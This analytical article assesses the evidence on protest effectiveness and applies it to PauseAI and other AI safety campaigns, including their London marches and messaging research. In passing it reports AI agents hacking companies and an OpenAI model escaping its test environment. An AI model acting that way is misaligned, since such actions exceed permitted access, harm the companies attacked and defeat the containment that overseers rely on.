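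Jacob, the commenter who had challenged the review's grading, thought social desirability bias might be hiding a backlash in the polls. This is people's tendency to give survey answers they think others approve of. The protests could have made climate action seem the respectable cause, so people surveyed afterwards may have claimed more support than they felt. Ozden replied that just 18% of the public backed the protesters, so any such pressure would more likely push answers the other way. Jacob answered that people can dislike the protesters and still feel they ought to support climate action. He is right that the 18% figure doesn't settle the matter, but his explanation requires the bias to have grown within three weeks by almost exactly as much as real support fell, on several different questions. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that little changed.

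### Experiments on extreme tactics

The best evidence against PauseAI's claim comes from experiments. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by the psychologists Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports six, three of them preregistered. Participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics, whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to abortion or opposition to Donald Trump. In five of the six experiments, this reaction also lowered support for the cause itself, largely regardless of participants' politics. The researchers traced the loss of support to people judging the tactics immoral, which made them feel less emotionally connected to the movement and then identify with it less.

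Feinberg and his colleagues defined extreme actions as ones that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Blocking a highway counts, even when nobody is violent. PauseAI's sentence is therefore wrong as written, because there is evidence that nonviolent protest can backfire.

The experiments and the polls conflict less than they appear to, because they make different comparisons. The experiments mainly compare more extreme tactics with milder ones, while the polls compare opinion before and after a disruptive campaign. A blockade could win less support than a march would have without reducing support. Experiments also usually show participants a single news item, whereas in real life people hear about a protest repeatedly, from friends and from partisan newspapers. Social Change Lab gave this as a reason for polling around real events. Its later polling was less reassuring.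 Rogers, Özden and colleagues reported "mixed signals" in their study of Animal Rising's disruption of the 2023 Grand National, a British horse race, although the protest drew much more public attention to its subject.

The evidence is more favourable for lawful, peaceful protest, which is what PauseAI organises. Dickens cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, based mostly on laboratory experiments, in which people who read about nonviolent protests became more supportive of the cause. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. Publication bias may therefore have inflated the effect, though the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the protests. PauseAI could defend its own protests with the narrower claim that lawful, peaceful protests seldom seem to backfire.

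### The radical flank

A disruptive group can also affect more moderate groups in the same movement. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that this radical flank effect can help or harm them. Confrontation can draw attention to an issue, so that "all boats rise", but violence can tarnish everyone associated with the cause.

Her example of the good outcome is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate organisations gained ground and won policy changes. This account of one case is plausible, but it relies on the order of events, and rising energy prices could also have made ministers more interested in insulation. The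 2022 polls offer a little more support. People became more willing to talk about the environment, contact their MP or attend a legal march, but not to join civil disobedience. They seem to have moved towards milder forms of action than those they saw on the news.

Because PauseAI bans lawbreaking, it can't be the radical flank, but it can benefit or suffer from having one. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist whom reports linked to Stop AI, a separate campaign group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Da Rui and Fournes describe any association with violence as potentially "catastrophic" for PauseAI and promise to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. This policy fits the evidence well, including Wasow's finding that violent protest lost votes in the 1960s.

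Some allies think lawful protest is too easy to ignore. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He said people have to come every day and be "actually annoying" to put pressure on a company.

### A protest of one

PauseAI claims that even a protest "with only one participant" can have a big impact, especially if the media cover it. The outcomes review does not support this. Ozden and Glover mostly studied large movements, and Ozden wrote that they "can't claim to have any solid understanding" of what small protests achieve.

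Famous examples such as Greta Thunberg, who began her school strike alone in 2018, are limited evidence for PauseAI. She is famous because of what followed, and nobody has counted the solitary protesters whom everyone ignored. The newsworthiness of AI is a better argument. *Go mobilize*, a case study of protests against genetically modified crops, reports that small AI protests have attracted outsized media coverage, as those earlier protests did. Coverage is a first step towards influence, but it can be unflattering.

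A lone protester can show commitment, but not that many voters care, which is what da Rui and Fournes want protests to show. Ozden and Glover's interviewees described *large* protests as credible signals of public opinion. PauseAI seems aware of this problem, since it advises organisers to crop their photographs closely to "make it feel more crowded". This may help on social media, but a politician who learns to discount such pictures will learn less from later protests, even large ones.

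### How much the evidence counts

Activists and their donors seem to have acted before seeing this research. Dickens had already donated to PauseAI US when he began his review, believing that protests probably worked but that all the evidence was weak. Afterwards he considered some of the evidence relatively strong and was more confident that protests work.

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, told Dickens in a reply that she wouldn't have given the studies much weight if they had found little effect, or a huge one. She admitted that this looked bad. But she thought that history offers too few cases, with too many uncontrolled variables, for such studies to change her own model of how protest works more than slightly. She also thought they defined success too narrowly.

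Elmore defends protest on other grounds. She argues that the debate about AI safety lacked people whose behaviour showed they were alarmed, and that turning up in person demonstrates commitment because it is hard to get people to do it. She also says protests bring a movement together and can help it in ways nobody planned. She compares protest to persuasive writing, which people do without first asking for a meta-analysis of whether it works.

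Elmore's scepticism about the studies is reasonable up to a point. They cover huge national protests, and she organises small ones, so even a perfect study of the Tea Party should shift her view only a little. But if the research is too remote to count against small AI protests, it can't count in their favour either, and PauseAI is promising volunteers more than it can support when it lists reasons "why protesting works". Some of Elmore's own reasons could be tested easily, for instance by checking whether people who attend a protest are still active a year later.

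PauseAI's leaders don't base their strategy on Social Change Lab's outcomes review either. Da Rui and Fournes's bibliography lists scholars and strategists of social movements, such as Charles Tilly and Hahrie Han, but not Social Change Lab. Meindertsma has written that protests are a small part of what PauseAI does, and that most of its results have probably come from volunteers quietly lobbying politicians.

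### The dispute over looking extreme

Critics within the AI safety community worry more about what protest might do to their field than about how the general public views it. *The international PauseAI protest*, a discussion of the group's early demonstrations, lists risks including polarising the issue and harming the reputation of existing safety work. It also lists a possible benefit, which is widening the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider politically acceptable. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argued that because AI safety lacks the scientific consensus that climate protesters could point to, blockading an AI company's office would make activists look like a "doomsayer caricature". PauseAI doesn't hold blockades, but the point about consensus applies to lawful rallies too. Dickens raised a similar doubt, noting that protests as widespread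 as those in his studies can't have had aims far outside the mainstream.

Another critic raised the risk of backfire with Elmore directly. He argued that most people are wary of an organised crowd with an unfamiliar cause, and that a placard explains much less than a leaflet. AI companies, he said, could then encourage the press to associate the protesters with vandals or anti-technology terrorists. He asked whether she had run polls or looked for research on how bystanders react. Elmore replied that no good dataset exists, that she was confident in her model of social change, and that the fear of backfire was baseless. Neither produced survey data. The experiments on nonviolent protest give Elmore some support, but "baseless" is too strong when most people have barely encountered the cause.

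Elmore also argued that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. A critic who had joined large German demonstrations over internet freedom and a railway station in Stuttgart didn't remember small protests leading up to them. He thought that a protest movement that fails to grow for many months is unlikely to start growing later. Elmore answered that apparently sudden protests, such as the Women's March, draw on years of earlier organising. This is a convincing argument that big protests depend on earlier organising, but it doesn't show that the organising has to take the form of small protests.

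Both sides can cite PauseAI's attendance figures. Elmore said that her San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40 people, though the group had spread to more cities. She has suggested that turnouts are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In Britain, attendance has doubled roughly every seven months, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. But that is fewer than two doublings in a year, and PauseAI organised its biggest London march, in February 2026, with other groups.

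Growth may also be the wrong test. One of Elmore's defenders pointed out that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident led to mass protests in Germany, which already had a strong environmental movement, but almost no protest in other countries. Da Rui and Fournes make a similar bet that an AI disaster or some other shock will briefly make a pause politically possible, and that only an existing movement will be able to use the opportunity. By this argument, a protest of 30 people is useful mainly as practice, and its value depends on whether the shock comes while the organisers are still active.

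## Whether the findings apply to protests about AI

On 28 February 2026 protesters marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) reported a turnout of more than 300 and called the march the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak at about 300. Pull the Plug, a new British group that organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI's protest the previous summer drew a few dozen people. The Tea Party rallies of 2009 drew at least 1,400 times as many people as the London march.

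### What 300 people might do to a vote

London has about nine million people, so 300 marchers are roughly 0.003% of its population. Dickens's pooled estimate was a gain of about 12 points of vote share for every 1% of the population that protests. That implies a gain of 0.04 points from the march, or 20 votes in a contest where 50,000 people vote. If the march counts as a national protest, the relevant population is the UK's 69 million, and the gain falls to 0.005 points.

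The true effect could easily be zero. The average Tea Party rally drew 0.16% of the local population, about 50 times London's share, and nobody knows whether the effect shrinks linearly below that level. A protest may need to reach a certain size before it gets news coverage or produces a lasting local group. Tea Party supporters could also vote Republican, and Women's March supporters could vote for a woman, but people who want a pause in AI may find no candidate proposing one. PauseAI US is trying hard to keep the cause nonpartisan.

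But the effect could be larger than this calculation suggests. Few people have settled views on an AI treaty, so their opinions on one may be easier to change than their opinions on tax. Small AI protests have attracted more press coverage than expected for their size. Votes are also an odd measure of success for a march that addressed its demand to chief executives. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning against quoting the review's figure of 2–5% in support of a protest this small.

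Later protests were bigger. PauseAI said that around 1,000 people joined its rally on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a little-known AI news site. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reported only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Hundreds more marched with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on 5 December. Even 1,000 people would imply only 0.13 points in London.

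PauseAI's British chapter is counting on its protests to grow. *One year of PauseAI UK* includes a scenario in which they keep doubling in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate gives about 700 for the November rally, which roughly fits either count. Reaching a million would take until the end of 2032. A commenter compared the scenario with an AI Futures Project forecast that AI will outperform top human experts by about February 2029. At the scenario's growth rate, a march at that time would draw about 10,600 people.

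The American numbers are also discouraging. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post addressed to effective altruists, reported that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. The march takes its name from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI.

### Conditions for success

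Social Change Lab's success-factors report emphasises nonviolence, large numbers and a favourable political context. AI protests have nearly all been peaceful, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon at the December march. Staying peaceful avoids a known way to lose support, but it is a weak predictor of success because many peaceful movements fail. AI protests have clearly not drawn large numbers.

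The political context is harder to judge. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey that Transformer cited, 72% of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But people who favour regulation may not care much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Campaigners also face rich opponents. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched a network of American political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who share their agenda.

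Social Change Lab has applied its research to AI directly. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (2025), by Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, describes a movement that is small, mostly based in rich countries, and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They call most existing advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". They also calculate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding, though almost any charitable cause would look tiny beside what AI companies spend on chips and data centres.

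In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab named five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. The AI safety movement had few of them at the time. People were more infatuated with the technology than afraid of it, no disaster had galvanised the public, and no leader had emerged to play the role Greta Thunberg played in the climate movement.

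Something like a trigger event came in September 2026. News broke that AI agents had hacked companies, and a researcher at Anthropic put the odds of humanity dying out within ten years at more than one in ten, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). The campaign's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only two people attended its first protest in 2023. On the day of a PauseAI protest at Downing Street, the deputy prime minister, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology.

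This fits Social Change Lab's view that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist. It is also the best evidence so far for da Rui and Fournes's bet that an established group can take advantage of a shock. But no more than about 1,000 people marched two months later. Even if "tens of thousands" means 20,000, at most one in 20 of those who signed up marched.

The five ingredients are more useful as a checklist than for predicting which movements will succeed. Social Change Lab wrote that they "consistently determine" whether a movement grows, but historians can find a trigger and a leader in almost any movement that grew. To show that the ingredients predict success, researchers would have to count the movements that had all five and still failed.

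The article also gets the order of events wrong in one of its examples. Social Change Lab wrote that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, after a facial recognition system misidentified him, became a rallying point for activists who forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before Detroit police arrested Williams. A better example is Project Maven, an American military AI programme that Google left after protests by its own staff, who have a kind of leverage over an AI company that outside protesters lack.

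### Concern and willingness to act

Social Change Lab uses the term "mobilization gap" for the difference between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act on it. Its director introduced the term in a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, and asked for $52,750 to study how to close the gap. The plan was to show people messages about different harms and see which ones led them to act.

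A preregistered randomised trial followed in March 2026, with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and Social Change Lab then measured how willing they were to act. On its mobilisation index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Participants were also more willing to act on harms happening now, and on harms to others they felt responsible for.

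The petition makes this better evidence than a poll of intentions, but signing one at the end of a survey takes much less effort than joining a march. The top score on the index is exactly 100, which suggests that Social Change Lab scaled the other harms against the leading one. If so, the scores don't show how many extra signatures a message about the environment would bring. If the trial used the eight groups planned in the proposal, each had about 430 people, so the order of the harms in the middle could be partly due to chance. The result for anger is even weaker, because the trial randomised what people read, not how they felt. People who were already politically active may be both angrier and readier to sign.

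Press accounts of Social Change Lab's research seem to give a different answer. Transformer reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) inferred from this that such weapons were the most likely cause of protest. If the trial is right, that inference is wrong, because people may not act on the harm that worries them most. A person can dread autonomous weapons and see no way to stop them, whereas opponents of a proposed data centre know where it would be built and which planning committee will decide on it. The network's bulletin lists refused planning applications in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh.

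Conversations at the London march also support the trial's result. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon that week, and Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about it. The marchers the reporter asked hadn't been following the dispute, but they often brought up data centres and water. This support is weak because one of the groups backing the march was coordinating protests against data centres that same weekend.

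Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents and also found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people, ranking last in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential, whereas Social Change Lab found that the environment ranked well ahead of jobs.

They offered three psychological explanations:

- **Avoidance of death.** People who are reminded that they will die tend to become defensive and dismiss the message.
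- **Exponential growth.** Most people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a sudden leap in AI capability sounds unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal reference.** People engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The obvious counterexample is nuclear war, which threatened everyone and still produced a large protest movement. Trippenbach and colleagues replied that people had seen Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of their own cities. Their answer is reasonable, but it implies that extinction messages could work for AI too, once people have seen a smaller disaster of the same kind.

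The surge of September 2026 may be an early case. Thousands of people joined a group whose whole message is catastrophe, six months after extinction had ranked last in a trial. But they had just read about both extinction and AI agents hacking real companies, and nobody can tell which story persuaded them. News may affect such rankings, since anger about child safety surged in the trial participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

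Campaigners may not have to choose a single message. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on focus groups of conservatives and liberals. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive story began with present concerns such as jobs and harm to children, went on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then raised the possibility of catastrophe. Focus groups are small, though, and people who approve of a message won't necessarily join a protest.

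### The precedent of genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won much of what they wanted within a few years, apparently without demonstrations of tens of thousands of people. Small groups attracted news coverage instead, for instance by occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which created a de facto European moratorium.

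The campaign against GM food is more relevant to PauseAI than the Tea Party is, because its protests were small, its opponents were powerful companies and it aimed to halt a new technology. It also shows that a movement can succeed before any disaster has proved it right. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep seem to have turned the public against GM food, though neither had much to do with it. But one success isn't enough to establish how often such campaigns work, and no one can separate the effect of the protests from that of mad cow disease.

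Several differences make the same result harder to achieve for AI. GM food offered shoppers almost nothing they would miss, while many people find AI useful. PauseAI can answer that its proposals would leave nearly all of today's AI legal. Supermarkets had other ingredients to sell and feared losing customers, but AI developers care less about short-term profit. The anti-GM campaign also had the support of farmers, consumer groups, churches, and Green parties in several governments. European countries could act individually, without a treaty or much fear of falling behind a military rival.

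The moratorium also achieved less than PauseAI wants. It kept GM crops out of European fields, while American farmers went on to plant more than 70 million hectares of them. A European ban on new AI models might similarly leave companies free to develop them elsewhere, and PauseAI is concerned about their development anywhere.

### Would a bigger movement ask for the right things?

Some people who take AI risk seriously hope that the protests stay small. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". He expects simplistic slogans to capture a popular movement and push it towards unworkable proposals. Specialists can revise their advice when the technology changes, but a crowd that has learned one demand is hard to redirect. In 2023, for example, PauseAI wanted a moratorium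 on models more powerful than GPT-4, a line that companies crossed long ago.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions, but it can't hold other groups to that rule. The marches of November and December 2026 ended at Downing Street two weeks apart. PauseAI asked for a moratorium on advanced AI, while Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug wanted state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. If environmental harms are what move people to act, marches like Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug's may grow faster than PauseAI's.

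Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied that many technical and policy experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex topics, and that some are "very rude and dismissive" about involving people at all. She thought the fear of political polarisation was more reasonable. She may well be right about the public's understanding, but that answers only part of Leicht's objection, because people can understand AI policy and still care more about a nearby data centre. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns on everyday harms would create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. That is plausible for rules such as safety testing, which would help with both, but much less plausible for a treaty to stop building more powerful systems.

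Leicht's alternative, leaving the work to insiders, also has problems. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, one of the insiders' main achievements, and the EU moved to delay and weaken its AI Act. Rules that few voters care about are easy to repeal, which is a good reason to want a public constituency even at some loss of precision.

Miller draws on the example of the British abolitionists, who combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support and defeated an industry deeply embedded in the economy. They founded their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807. Full abolition took roughly three more decades. They could make the same demand throughout those first 20 years, whereas PauseAI's first threshold was out of date within three years.
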